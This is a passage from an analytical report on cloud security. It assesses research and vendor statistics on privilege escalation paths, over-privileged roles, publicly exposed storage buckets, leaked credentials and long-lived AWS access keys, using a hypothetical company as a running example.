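Each of the two real accounts contained a path of at least five steps, and none of the older tools found either path. This is good evidence that long paths exist in real companies and that a clean report from a popular tool doesn't rule them out. But two paths are only weak evidence of how well TAC would do elsewhere, because a tool that finds only half of all such paths would still have a one in four chance of finding both.

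TAC's perfect score on the invented accounts is also less impressive than it looks, because the test contained the kinds of path that TAC was built to find. Hu and Khurshid used AWS's documentation and earlier research on escalation both to write the templates and to guide the language model. The invented accounts were also simpler than the real ones. They averaged 137 entities and 1,225 connections, compared with 204 entities and 18,321 connections in the real accounts. Even the invented account with the most connections had less than half as many as the less connected of the two real accounts.

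Kazdagli and colleagues tested their own program on 14 real AWS configurations from commercial organizations and found kinds of attack that PMapper couldn't detect. This result adds some support from a larger set of real accounts, though the two papers share an author. Neither paper used a random sample of accounts, so neither provides a rate for companies in general.

Companies may also never find their paths because of privacy concerns. Most of these tools require a customer to hand over all its permission settings, which some hospitals, banks and government bodies refuse to do. The second version of TAC instead asks the customer whether particular identities have particular permissions, and the customer can decline to answer. On the invented accounts, it missed 57% of paths with a limit of 10 questions and 27% with a limit of 100. It found the paths in both real accounts within 60 questions.

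### How many machines have dangerous roles

Datadog's 2024 study has the most detailed public counts of over-privileged machines. Each row below has its own unit, and the percentages can't be added because one machine may have several kinds of dangerous permission. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines that share the work of running many programs.

| Dangerous permission (Datadog, 2024) | Unit | Share |
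|---|---|---|
| Full administrator permissions | AWS virtual machines | Under 1% |
| Permissions that lead to administrator | AWS virtual machines | 2.8% |
| Access to other machines in the account | AWS virtual machines | 4.3% |
| Broad access to data, such as every bucket | AWS virtual machines | 17.6% |
| Permission to edit the whole project | Google Cloud virtual machines | 13% |
| Permission to read the project's storage only | Google Cloud virtual machines | 20% |
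| A dangerous role on the cluster's machines | AWS Kubernetes clusters | 10% |
| A privileged service account on the cluster's machines | Google Cloud Kubernetes clusters | 15% |

An intruder who takes over a typical AWS machine is unlikely to gain control of the whole account straight away. The more common danger is that the machine's role can read far too much data, which is enough for a theft like the one at Capital One.

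The Google Cloud figures are higher largely because Google provides a default service account for virtual machines, and in many projects that account has permission to edit almost everything. A customer can have an over-privileged machine without anyone choosing to grant it that access. Datadog left out projects whose administrators had removed this permission. It also didn't count Azure machines, because too few of its customers supplied the necessary records.

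Over-privileged machines became less common between 2023 and 2024. Datadog (2023) found sensitive permissions on 23% of AWS machines and 37% of Google Cloud machines, and a year later the shares were about 18% and 33%. The 2026 edition doesn't count over-privileged machines, so it can't show whether the improvement continued.

Datadog's definitions probably miss some dangerous roles. A role counts as having broad access to data only if it can read all resources of some kind or has one of certain ready-made AWS policies. A role that can read only Brindle's salary bucket wouldn't qualify, even if it belonged to the booking website. Datadog's published list of permissions for moving around an account includes connecting to other machines but not taking on another role. Datadog might therefore not have counted the role that let Brindle's intruder reach the payroll data.

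The definitions may also count some harmless roles. They are based on the permissions in a role's attached policies, and don't mention permissions boundaries or organization-wide limits that might block the same actions. Few companies seem to use organization-wide limits for data perimeters, so I expect this error to be smaller than the omissions.

A business that buys a monitoring or logging service often creates a role in its AWS account that the supplier can use, so an intruder who breaks into the supplier can also get into the customer's account. In 2024, Datadog found that 10% of these third-party integrations let the supplier read all the data in the account or take over the account. The median organization had three integration roles and the average was 10.2, so a minority had a great many. If each role independently had a 10% chance of being dangerous, an organization with three would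 have a 27% chance of at least one dangerous role, and one with ten would have a 65% chance.

Another 2% of integration roles did not require an external ID, a value that tells the supplier's customers apart. Without it, an attacker who signs up with the same supplier may be able to trick the supplier's system into accessing another customer's account.

Newer figures from other companies are harder to interpret. The security company Tenable studied records from cloud and business systems between April and October 2025, and extended its AI findings to December. According to DQ Channels' *Tenable Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026 flags exposure gap* (2026), 18% of organizations had given AI services administrator permissions that they rarely audited. The article also attributes 52% of "higher-risk exposure" to non-human identities and 37% to human users, but doesn't explain what it counts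 or what makes up the remaining 11%.

Non-human, or machine, identities include roles, service accounts and the accounts of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* (2026) reports on a Palo Alto Networks survey in which organizations had an average of 109 machine identities for every human one. Executives tended to believe their companies kept permissions to a minimum, but security staff disagreed. The article attributes the difference to executives thinking mainly about people's accounts. The survey suggests why nobody has checked many machine identities, but it can't show how many have dangerous permissions.

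### Does an unused permission matter?

Some of the most alarming statistics about cloud permissions, including Unit 42's 99% figure, compare the permissions identities have with the ones they use. Unit 42's figure is based on permissions unused for 60 days. If one unused permission is enough for an identity to count as over-privileged, almost every identity will. Suppose an identity has 50 permissions, each with an independent 90% chance of being used within 60 days. The chance that at least one goes unused is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A company could match the 99% figure even if its identities used nine-tenths of their permissions.

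Security companies have also claimed for years that cloud identities use only about 1% of their permissions. That share depends heavily on how many operations the provider offers. AWS has more than 14,000, so an administrator with permission for all of them would have to use about 140 different ones to reach 1%. When AWS adds a service, the administrator's percentage falls, even if the company changes no settings and the administrator does the same work.

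Both figures show that companies grant more permissions than they need, but they don't measure how many identities an intruder could use to take over an account. Most unused permissions wouldn't help an intruder. An unused permission matters only if the intruder controls an identity that holds it, no denial or limit blocks it, and it gives the intruder something useful, either alone or combined with other permissions. An unused permission to list the company's virtual machines is a much smaller problem than an unused permission that lets a role edit its own policy.

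Unused permissions are still a risk, though, because AWS doesn't consider past use when it authorizes a request. DQ Channels reports that 49% of the identities with critical excessive permissions in Tenable's data were dormant. To use a dormant identity, an intruder would still need its credentials or, if it is a role, control of a principal the role trusts. But the owner could probably delete many dormant identities without disrupting anyone's work, so they are a sensible place to start reducing permissions.

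Google Cloud, like AWS, has a tool that suggests narrower policies based on the permissions an identity has used. Tafani-Dereeper recommends such tools, and also suggests recording which permissions a program needs while developers are still building it. These tools can remove many excess permissions, but they can't reliably find escalation paths, because a program may use every permission in a path. If Brindle checked the previous 60 days in late November, the website's permissions to create machines and attach roles would look unnecessary. In January they would look essential, because the website would have used both over Christmas. An intruder could use them to reach the maintenance role in either month.

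## How many storage buckets are open to the public?

Anyone on the internet can open Brindle's bucket of scanned delivery notes. Estimates of the share of real buckets that are open range from about 1.5% to about 14%, largely because researchers looked at different buckets and defined "open" differently.

### How a bucket becomes public

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways for an owner to open a bucket in S3, AWS's file storage service. An access control list names the people and groups who may use one bucket or one file. A bucket policy also controls access, but it is written in the same language as other AWS policies, and a single policy can cover a whole folder or apply only under certain conditions.

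An access control list can grant permissions to everyone, or to anyone signed in to AWS. The second option includes every AWS customer, but an administrator could easily think it covers only colleagues.

New S3 buckets were already private in 2018, but one careless grant could open a bucket to strangers. A public access block keeps a bucket closed even if someone later grants access to everyone. The customer can apply it to one bucket or to a whole account. If Brindle's administrator had applied it to the account, the employee who wanted to share delivery notes would have had to find another way. Azure has a similar setting for storage accounts, which hold groups of containers. Datadog recommends blocking public access for the whole AWS account and using an organization-wide limit to stop anyone from removing the block.

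### Listing, reading and writing

The owner of a bucket can separately allow the public to list its files, read them or write new ones. Many websites need to allow only reading, because a visitor's browser already has the address of each picture on the page and can load it without a list of what else is in the bucket.

Exposing only the list of files in a bucket can still do harm. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) describes a bucket in which a US defense contractor had exposed the names of hundreds of documents. Strangers couldn't open the documents, but the names and other details revealed a lot about the company's work.

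Continella and colleagues tested all three permissions on 240,461 S3 buckets between February and June 2018. To test reading, they chose up to 30 files at random from each bucket they could list and requested each file's metadata, not its contents. To test writing, they tried to upload a text file that explained the problem and how to fix it.

| What a stranger could do | Buckets | Share of all buckets found |
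|---|---|---|
| List the files | 34,145 | 14.2% |
| Read at least some of the listed files | 27,492 | 11.4% |
| Write new files | 6,599 | 2.7% |

The figure for readable buckets is probably too low, because a bucket that lets anyone read its files but not list them would look private in this test.

Write access is the rarest of the three and often the most dangerous, because an attacker can replace files that other people trust. In February 2018, a Los Angeles Times website ran a cryptocurrency miner on its visitors' computers after someone overwrote a file in the newspaper's bucket. Continella and colleagues found 5,196 websites that loaded files from S3 buckets. An attacker could have changed the page's pictures or layout on 175 of them and inserted harmful code or documents on 39.

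They also found 13 websites that loaded files from buckets that no longer existed. No two S3 buckets in their study could share a name, but once a customer deleted a bucket, anyone could create a new one with the old name. Suppose Brindle deletes a bucket of logos but forgets to remove its address from the booking website. A stranger who creates a bucket with that name can choose what Brindle's visitors see. The same can happen if Brindle points part of its own web address at a bucket and later deletes the bucket, because AWS didn't check that the new bucket's creator owned the web address. A tool that inspects only Brindle's existing buckets could miss this, because the mistake is in whatever still refers to the deleted bucket.

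### Open on purpose

Companies use public buckets to host websites and share data sets. Over half the files in the public buckets that Continella and colleagues found were JPEGs.

Datadog advises companies to publish website files through a content delivery network instead of a public bucket. Such a network keeps copies of the files on many servers and sends them to visitors, which is usually faster and cheaper. If more companies used one, a public bucket would be stronger evidence of a mistake.

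Cable and colleagues looked for mistakes with a tool that checks file names against 60 patterns that suggest sensitive files, such as private keys and copies of databases. They report that 10.6% of the public buckets they found contained at least one match. But their counts for each source of bucket names add up to only about 9,900 such buckets, or about 6% of the 173,000 public buckets, even before removing duplicates. Either figure is only a rough guide to the number of mistakes, because a file can match a pattern without containing a secret, and a scanned passport called "image 14" would match nothing.

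### What name-guessing misses

Researchers scanning S3 from outside have no directory of buckets. Names can have dozens of characters, so they can't try every possible name. They have to guess likely names or find ones that have already leaked.

Continella and colleagues did both. They found 132,686 buckets by guessing millions of names, which they made by altering and combining English words. They found another 105,307 in a security company's records of queries to the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up web addresses. These records include bucket names because a bucket's name is usually part of its web address. Searching websites for links to buckets added 2,468.

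Cable and colleagues argued that guesses of this kind miss many vulnerable buckets because they find mainly short, simple names. People tend to name buckets with a mixture of ordinary words, technical terms and random characters, and among buckets whose names had leaked, the vulnerable ones tended to have more complicated names. They counted a public bucket as vulnerable if it contained apparently sensitive files, or if strangers could write to it, delete from it or change its permissions.

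Their system, Stratosphere, borrows methods that researchers developed for guessing passwords. The most successful version breaks known bucket names into parts and learns which patterns are common. For example, "brindle-invoices-2021" has the pattern word, word, number. The program estimates how likely a new name is by multiplying the frequency of its pattern by the frequency of each part:

P(name) = P(pattern) × P(first part) × P(second part) × …

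It then generates names at random according to these probabilities. About 2% of its 14.7 million guesses were real buckets.

Over comparable periods, Stratosphere found 1.4 times as many buckets with sensitive files as Cable and colleagues' own version of the earlier scanner, and 2.4 times as many that let strangers change files or permissions. Cable and colleagues also claim that earlier work underestimated the problem by more than five times, but the evidence for this is weaker because their tool's 60 patterns may have caught files that Continella and colleagues didn't look for. The examples in the older study cover only nine file types.

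The rebuilt scanner may also have been worse than the original. Cable and colleagues had to choose some settings themselves because Continella and colleagues hadn't published them all. Over 99% of the names the rebuilt scanner found had three or four characters. In the original study, combinations of three or four characters accounted for less than 4% of the buckets found by guessing, and most of the buckets found that way came from single dictionary words. The original study also took nearly half its buckets from DNS records or websites, so its sample wasn't limited to names that are easy to guess.

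Even within one study, the share of buckets that are public varies greatly with the source of the bucket names. The percentages below are calculated from Cable and colleagues' bucket counts for AWS, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider.

| Source of the names | Buckets found | Public | Public buckets with apparently sensitive files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing search results | 16,998 | 25% | 26% |
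| DNS records from VirusTotal | 91,414 | 19% | 14% |
| DNS records from Farsight | 773,595 | 12% | 3% |
| Rebuilt earlier scanner | 125,712 | 13% | 1% |
| Random characters | 77,985 | 6% | 1% |
| Stratosphere, word patterns | 286,610 | 5% | 2% |

A search engine is most likely to list buckets that someone has linked to from a web page, which helps explain why many of them are public. Stratosphere also finds private buckets that have ordinary names but nobody has linked to. Cable and colleagues found about 2.1 million buckets across all their sources, of which 173,000 (about 8%) were public. They report 13%, which doesn't match those counts. Neither percentage is a good estimate for all buckets, because the total depends on how many names the researchers took from each source.

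### Why monitoring companies report lower figures

Datadog found in September 2024 that 1.48% of its customers' S3 buckets were effectively public, about a tenth of the share that Continella and colleagues found in 2018. Buckets may have become safer since 2018, but the two figures would probably differ even if bucket security had not changed.

A monitoring company can count the buckets in its customers' accounts whatever their names. Many of these hold logs, backups and temporary files that no outsider has reason to look up. An outside scan misses most of them, so public buckets make up a larger share of the buckets it finds than of those the monitoring company counts.

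Suppose a share *p* of all buckets is public, and a scan is *r* times as likely to find a public bucket as a private one. The share of public buckets in the scan will be

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If 1.5% of buckets are public and the scan finds public and private buckets equally easily, it will report 1.5%. It will report 7% if public buckets are five times as easy to find, and 14% if they are 11 times as easy. This difference alone could explain the gap between the two studies, though nobody has measured the ratio *r*.

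The owners differ too, because an outside scan also finds the buckets of hobbyists, failed startups and others who don't pay for monitoring. Datadog's figure is probably closer to what a well-run company would find in its own account. Outside scans are better for showing what an attacker could find, which depends more on the number of open buckets than on the percentage.

### Who looks for open buckets?

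An open bucket may stay unnoticed for years if nobody guesses its name. To find out who guesses bucket names, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) set up decoy S3 buckets with invented sensitive files and recorded every request (*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*).

The study started with 112 buckets in February 2022 and left them open for six months. A stranger listed the contents of the first one within 40 minutes. At least one request came from each of 6,567 internet addresses, although many only checked whether a bucket existed.

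On average, 195 addresses visited each bucket named after a company such as Tesla or Walmart, compared with about one for each control bucket. The researchers also leaked the names of some randomly named buckets, in places such as a tweet and a page of public code. Those buckets averaged only six addresses each, so most people scanning for buckets seem to guess names rather than wait for leaks. They also seem to choose their targets, because five of the six buckets named after Tesla each received more requests than the bucket named "612", even though "612" is much shorter and simpler.

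Visitors looked much more often than they took or changed anything. Over 700 addresses tried to download a file, most often a fake list of clients. About 100 uploaded something, usually an empty file, but 16 buckets received malicious files. Only one visitor tried to delete one of the researchers' own files. The first successful download came 27 days after the buckets opened, so an owner who noticed the mistake within a week would probably have avoided this kind of theft.

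A download doesn't prove bad intent, because some people search for open buckets to warn the owners or collect a reward. The second experiment was a clearer test of intent. In October 2022 the researchers opened 120 buckets named after 60 large US companies and put a document in each with login details for a server. They changed the password in the document every hour, so if someone tried a password on the server, the researchers could tell when that person, or an accomplice, had taken it from the bucket.

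Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document. Eight of them tried the login details in it, making over 3,000 attempts in total. The document left three digits of the password for the reader to fill in, and three of the eight tried all 1,000 combinations. This shows that at least some strangers read what they find in open buckets and use it to try to break into other systems. One of the eight used addresses belonging to a security-testing company, so even a professional may go further than the bucket's owner would expect.

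Buckets named after companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws attracted about 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for other companies. Reward payments may attract scanners, but companies with more to protect may also be more likely to run such programs. Both experiments probably overstate the attention a small firm like Brindle would get, since most of the names belonged to famous organizations.

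AWS provided little protection. It warned the researchers about only four of their 232 decoys, and in the second experiment its warnings came after reports from people who had searched for buckets with a company's name. Cable and colleagues also set up 35 open decoys on AWS. Strangers began visiting them within a day, but AWS took four months to send its first warning.

### Passwords and keys in open buckets

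El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched open buckets for secrets that could give an intruder access to other systems. They used GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets. In January 2024 it listed 453,296 buckets across AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean.

They downloaded about nine million files of ten types that developers often use to store settings or code. Removing duplicates left 5.3 million. A program searched these for text that looked like a password or key, then tested each match with a harmless request to the relevant service to see whether it still worked. This excluded expired keys and made-up examples.

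The researchers found 215 working secrets in 192 files. Nearly half were AWS access keys, and 32 were Google Cloud service account keys. Even if every file came from a different bucket, they found secrets in only about one open bucket in 2,400.

The true number is higher, because the researchers searched only certain files for certain kinds of secret. As a check, they downloaded everything in 400 open buckets and found one more working secret, in a compressed archive that their main search would have skipped. One case can't give a reliable rate, but if one bucket in 400 held a secret like this, the buckets on the search engine's list would contain over 1,000 that they missed.

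One secret can also expose far more than the bucket it came from. The researchers found an AWS key in a government-sector organization's bucket that gave access to 230 other buckets, some of which appeared to hold financial data and backups. Another organization had exposed a key to its security software's control panel, which an intruder could have used to add user accounts and switch off alarms. Each of these mistakes would add only one bucket to a count of public buckets.

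With help from a volunteer security group, the researchers reported 160 of the secrets to their owners. Five months later, the owners had acted on 95 of them. In 25 of those cases, they had hidden the file or closed the bucket but left the key working, so anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. In only 19 cases did the owner close the bucket, hide the file and cancel the key.

The government-sector organization hid its file the day after the warning, but within a week the file was public again. The researchers suspect an automatic program republished it with the same permissions. The organization hid it a second time but still didn't cancel the key.

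### Have safer defaults reduced exposure?

AWS began blocking public access on new buckets in April 2023, and Microsoft did the same for new Azure storage accounts after November 2023, according to Datadog. A single careless grant no longer makes a new bucket public, because the owner must also remove the block. Google planned to start disabling service account keys by default in June 2024 if it found that they had leaked, according to El Yadmani and colleagues. This limits the damage from an open bucket but doesn't close it.

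The AWS and Azure changes apply to new storage. Closing every old public bucket would break websites that depend on them, and providers can't easily tell which owners meant to publish their files. An old bucket therefore stays open until its owner acts, and many owners aren't paying attention. Cable and colleagues found 4,769 public buckets in which strangers had left files, many of them warnings that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterward, apparently without noticing.

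Before the new defaults, buckets didn't seem to be getting safer over time. Cable and colleagues found that AWS buckets updated in the past year were four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years earlier. They suggest that this was because AWS's permissions had become more complicated. But they could make this comparison only for buckets whose access control lists were publicly readable, and owners may already have deleted the most vulnerable old buckets.

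Datadog's figures show what happened around the time of the change:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets that are effectively public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| S3 buckets with a public access block | 73% | 79% |
| Azure containers that are effectively public | 5% | 2.6% |

On AWS, the block became more common, but the share of public buckets hardly changed. If no blocked bucket was public, about 5.6% of unblocked buckets were public in 2023 and about 7% in 2024. The block seems to have spread mainly to new buckets and to old ones that were already private. It can prevent future mistakes in those buckets but doesn't close the ones that are already public.

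The public share of Azure containers fell much more, from 5% to 2.6% in a year. New containers alone probably can't explain this, because even if every new one was private, the total number would have had to almost double. Some owners probably also made old containers private, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

The number of open buckets listed by the search engine GrayhatWarfare also fell, from 647,673 in July 2023 to 453,296 in January 2024. But the whole fall came before late September, and the total then rose. The Google Cloud count dropped by 73% in about ten weeks, which is hard to explain by owners closing their buckets. GrayhatWarfare removes buckets on request, and it may also have changed how it scans.

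El Yadmani and colleagues conclude that AWS's new default is probably not enough, because so many buckets with private information are still open. They are right that the default doesn't fix old buckets, but their count doesn't separate buckets created before April 2023 from later ones, so it can't show how well the default protects new ones. Datadog's data come from September 2024, less than a year and a half after AWS's change, so they can't show whether exposure has fallen by 2026.

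If Brindle's employee opened the delivery notes bucket before April 2023, AWS's new default did not close it, because the default blocks public access only on buckets created since then.

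## Why do old access keys stay valid?

AWS doesn't cancel an access key when it gets old or its holder leaves, so the contractor's key from 2019 will work until someone at Brindle revokes it.

### How a key outlives its purpose

An AWS access key belongs to an IAM user, an identity in the account with its own long-term credentials. Each user can have up to two keys, and AWS shows the secret part of a key only once, when someone creates it, according to Tenable's *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys*. Developers often paste the secret into a program or settings file, so anyone who copies the file also gets the key.

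Revoking a key takes moments, but it may break something that depends on it. Suppose the contractor wrote a program that sends delivery records to Brindle's accountants every quarter. It has run unattended since 2019, and nobody remembers which key it uses. Leaving the key alone causes no visible problem, but if the administrator deletes it, the program will fail weeks later, when the cause is no longer obvious.

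GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes most of the delay in replacing leaked secrets to this fear of outages. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, asserts this without measuring it, but the explanation is plausible, especially when several programs share one key.

AWS customers can reduce the risk by deactivating a key before they delete it, because they can reactivate it if a program stops working. AWS also allows up to two keys per user, so an administrator can create a second key, move each program to it, deactivate the first and delete it once everything has run for a while. The last steps are easy to forget because the programs already work with the new key.

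### Old, unused and leaked keys

A company may use a six-year-old key every night to make its backups. Deleting that key without a replacement would do more harm than good. A key that no program has used for months is a better candidate for deletion, whatever its age. If a key has leaked, strangers may have copied it, and its owner should revoke it immediately, even if it is a day old and an important program depends on it.

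Posture data can show when a customer created a key and last used it, but usually not whether a stranger has a copy. In 2023, Datadog found that 49% of AWS users with keys had one that nobody had used for 90 days, up from 40% a year earlier. In 2024, it found that 60% had a key more than a year old, and over half of those users had not used their credentials for 90 days. At least 30% of users with keys therefore had one that was old and apparently unused.

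Some of those keys may still be needed. Brindle's quarterly program could easily go 91 days between runs, and a program that prepares annual accounts would look unused for most of the year. An administrator who deactivates such keys before deleting them can reactivate any that turn out to be needed.

### How old are the keys?

Datadog has published the ages of its customers' keys since 2023. Its figures cover AWS users, Google Cloud service accounts and Entra ID applications that have at least one working key.

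| Share with a key older than | AWS users | Google Cloud service accounts | Entra ID applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, in 2024 | 60% | 62% | 46% |
| One year, in 2025 | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| One year, in 2026 | 57% | 59% | 34% |
| Three years, in 2023 | 20% | About 17% | No figure |
| Three years, in 2026 | 30% | 29% | About 13% |

The one-year figures for 2026 come from subtraction. Datadog counts only each AWS user's oldest key and reports that 43% of these keys were created in the past year, so the other 57% of users with keys must have one that is more than a year old.

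The share of Entra ID applications with a key over three years old has fallen from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%, the opposite of the trend for the others. Two-thirds of Entra ID applications with keys now have one less than a year old, so either many applications are new or their owners replace keys more often.

The AWS figures also allow a rough estimate of how long keys survive. Suppose that customers create keys at a constant rate, and that a fraction *s* of the keys over a year old survive each further year. The share over three years old then equals the share over one year old, reduced by *s* twice:

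0.30 = 0.57 × *s*²

This gives *s* ≈ 0.73, so the stock of keys over a year old shrinks by only about 27% a year. The same assumptions let us fill in the ages between one and three years:

| Age of the user's oldest key | Share of AWS users with keys |
|---|---|
| Under one year | 43% |
| One to two years | 16% (estimate) |
| Two to three years | 11% (estimate) |
| Over three years | 30% |

The second group is 64% smaller than the first, but the third is only 27% smaller than the second. Customers seem to get rid of many keys early, perhaps because they made them for tests or short projects. Keys that last past their first year tend to stay valid, and about half of them would still work two years later. The same calculation gives a yearly loss of 30% for Google Cloud and 38% for Entra ID.

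The estimate of a 27% yearly loss on AWS assumes that customers create keys at a constant rate, which is doubtful. If they created 10% more keys each year, there would be more young keys for every old one, and the true loss would be about 20%. If they created 10% fewer each year, it would be about 35%. The share of AWS users with keys over three years old has also risen by half since 2023, which wouldn't happen if creation and deletion had long been steady. The calculation also follows only users' oldest keys, so it misses cases where someone deletes a newer key and keeps the old one. The 27% is therefore a rough guide, but under all of these growth rates, most keys over a year old survive another year.

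### How keys leak

Developers leak keys most visibly through code. They keep code in repositories, which are shared folders that record every change, and many repositories on GitHub are public. In *Pushed by Accident* (2022), an interview study of how developers handle secrets, five developers described accidentally publishing settings files that contained credentials, and two had leaked AWS credentials. One found that strangers had used the leaked secrets to mine cryptocurrency on their systems.

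In 2016, intruders found an AWS key in Uber's code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million people. Security specialists make the same mistake. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials for several highly privileged AWS accounts in a public repository.

Deleting the key from the latest version of the code doesn't help much, because the repository keeps the earlier versions and other people may have copied them. Keys also leak through build logs, which record how a program is assembled and tested, and through container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. GitGuardian found that about 28% of the incidents it studied began entirely outside code repositories, in places such as chat and collaboration tools.

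Scanning a company's code can also miss keys that enter a website later. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined the landing pages of about ten million websites as a visitor's browser would load them. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 283 for AWS. Of the keys in JavaScript files, 62% were in files that build tools had combined from smaller ones. One AWS key gave access to the databases and stored secrets of a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

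Malicious software components leak keys even when the owners have published nothing. Attackers hid a worm called Shai-Hulud, a program that spreads by itself, in components on npm, a public library for JavaScript developers. When a developer or a build system installed an infected component, the worm searched the machine for secrets and published them on GitHub. It also used stolen credentials to infect more components.

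The first wave, in September 2025, infected about 150 components, according to GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud*. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reported that the wave exposed 278 secrets, including 139 temporary GitHub tokens that expired when the build finished. Only 37 of the 278 secrets still worked at the time of the analysis.

The second wave was much larger. By 26 November 2025 the worm had infected 754 components, according to GitGuardian's *Shai-Hulud 2*. The report counted 33,185 different secrets and confirmed that 3,760 still worked. The attackers had added a step to collect secrets from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but the file meant to hold them was almost always empty. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) suggests that the step handled all three clouds together, so a failure in one stopped collection from all three.

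Cloud credentials leaked anyway because the worm also copied settings and files from the infected machines. According to IT Voice, researchers at the security company Check Point confirmed that 373 AWS, 300 Google Cloud and 115 Azure credentials were exposed, though many entries were duplicates.

### What owners do after a leak

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the websites where they found keys and asked them to remove and revoke the keys. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, though AWS customers revoked 55% of theirs. Some owners may have thought that hiding a key was enough, and others may have had keys that were harmless or used by too many programs to revoke easily.

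About six months after the emails, owners had revoked more of the keys, and 56% of those that worked at the start still worked. But more keys were visible on the websites than at two weeks. Demir and colleagues think developers had accidentally published them again. A company that removes a key from a web page but leaves it in the build system may put it back with the next update.

GitGuardian's retests suggest that owners who don't respond early may never respond. In January 2026 it tested secrets for many services that had been valid when it found them in public code:

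| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |

Owners had revoked 23% of the secrets from 2025 within about a year at most, but only 36% of the secrets from 2022. GitGuardian had also tested the 2022 group a year earlier and found that nearly 70% were still valid, so less than a tenth of those stopped working over the following year.

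Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) found even slower revocation on AWS. Truffle Security, which makes a program for finding secrets, retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public since August 2022, and 88% still worked. Among the 2,903 working keys whose creation date it could read, the median age was five years. Only 13.7% of these had a newer key beside them, and Truffle Security concluded that owners had never replaced the rest.

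That conclusion follows partly from how Truffle Security chose the keys. It counted only keys that still worked, and an owner who replaces a key properly also revokes the old one. The sample therefore shows that many owners didn't act, but not how many did. Many of the accounts are also ones that nobody seems to care about. The median spend in July 2026 was three cents among accounts whose bills Truffle Security could see.

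Truffle Security found that a minority of the keys, 768, gave full control of a company's AWS account. Of these, 526 belonged to the root user, the account's owner identity. The study doesn't show whether attackers used any of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026).

### How quickly do strangers try a leaked key?

Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, measured how soon strangers try to use published AWS keys. They posted decoy keys on two websites every half hour for about a week. The keys had no permissions, but any attempt to use one raised an alarm. Strangers tried 82% of the keys on a code-hosting site, always about 30 minutes after publication. On a site for sharing snippets of text, they tried 9%, after 12 to 48 hours.

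Three later experiments tested more places. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) gives times for the company's own test, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives times for a test by the security company Cybenari. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test by Clutch Security, also a security company.

| Where the key was | Orca | Clutch | Cybenari (fastest time) |
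|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 2 minutes | A few minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI, a library of Python components | No figure | Several hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin, a text-sharing site | No figure | Several hours | 50 minutes |
| npm | No figure | Never | Under 60 seconds |
| Docker Hub, a library of container images | No figure | A few minutes | 6.9 days |
| S3 bucket | 8 hours | No figure | No figure |
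| AWS's own container registry | 4 months | No figure | No figure |

All three agree on GitHub, where people evidently run programs that continuously search new code. Clutch and Cybenari contradict each other on npm and Docker Hub, perhaps because they packaged the keys differently or because a scanner happened to be running during only one of the tests. The fastest time doesn't measure how many keys strangers find. Bourke and Grzelak's 82% and 9% are more useful for that, though they come from 2018.

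Some of these visitors mean no harm. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center planted keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. The strangers in Clutch's test, by contrast, explored the test accounts and tried to gain more permissions and run costly computing jobs at the owner's expense.

Brindle can't learn much from the experiments about the contractor's key, because that key may never have appeared in public. The contractor's old laptop or an early copy of their code could expose the key on any day until Brindle revokes it.

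### Does rotation help?

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, often every 30, 90 or 120 days. Clutch argues that rotation "solves nothing" because attackers use leaked keys within minutes, and it is right about keys on GitHub. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key that leaks at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average.

But for many leaked keys, it takes much longer before a stranger first tries them. If a company rotates its keys every *R* days and the first attempt comes *d* days after the leak, the chance that the key still works is 1 − *d*/*R*, or zero if *d* is greater than *R*.

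| Delay before first use | Chance the key still works, rotated every 90 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 days | 94% | 83% |
| 4 months | 0% | 0% |

Rotation would have stopped both the visitor who took four months to use Orca's key in the container registry and the intruder in Mandiant's case who used keys in 2025 that had probably leaked in 2022. Clutch's claim is too strong, and the company has a commercial interest in it because it sells security for machine identities. Regular rotation mainly protects against the use of old copies of a key. It has to include revoking the old key, and an insecure build system may leak the new one in the same way.

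Only a very fast response can help once a key is on GitHub. Some services disable leaked keys themselves. AWS instead attaches a "quarantine" policy to the user, which blocks some harmful actions but leaves the key working. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, an attacker can still do serious damage with the actions the policy permits. Truffle Security found the policy on 12% of the active IAM users whose leaked keys it examined. Of the users with the policy, 112 had a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so the owners had ignored the problem for about three years.

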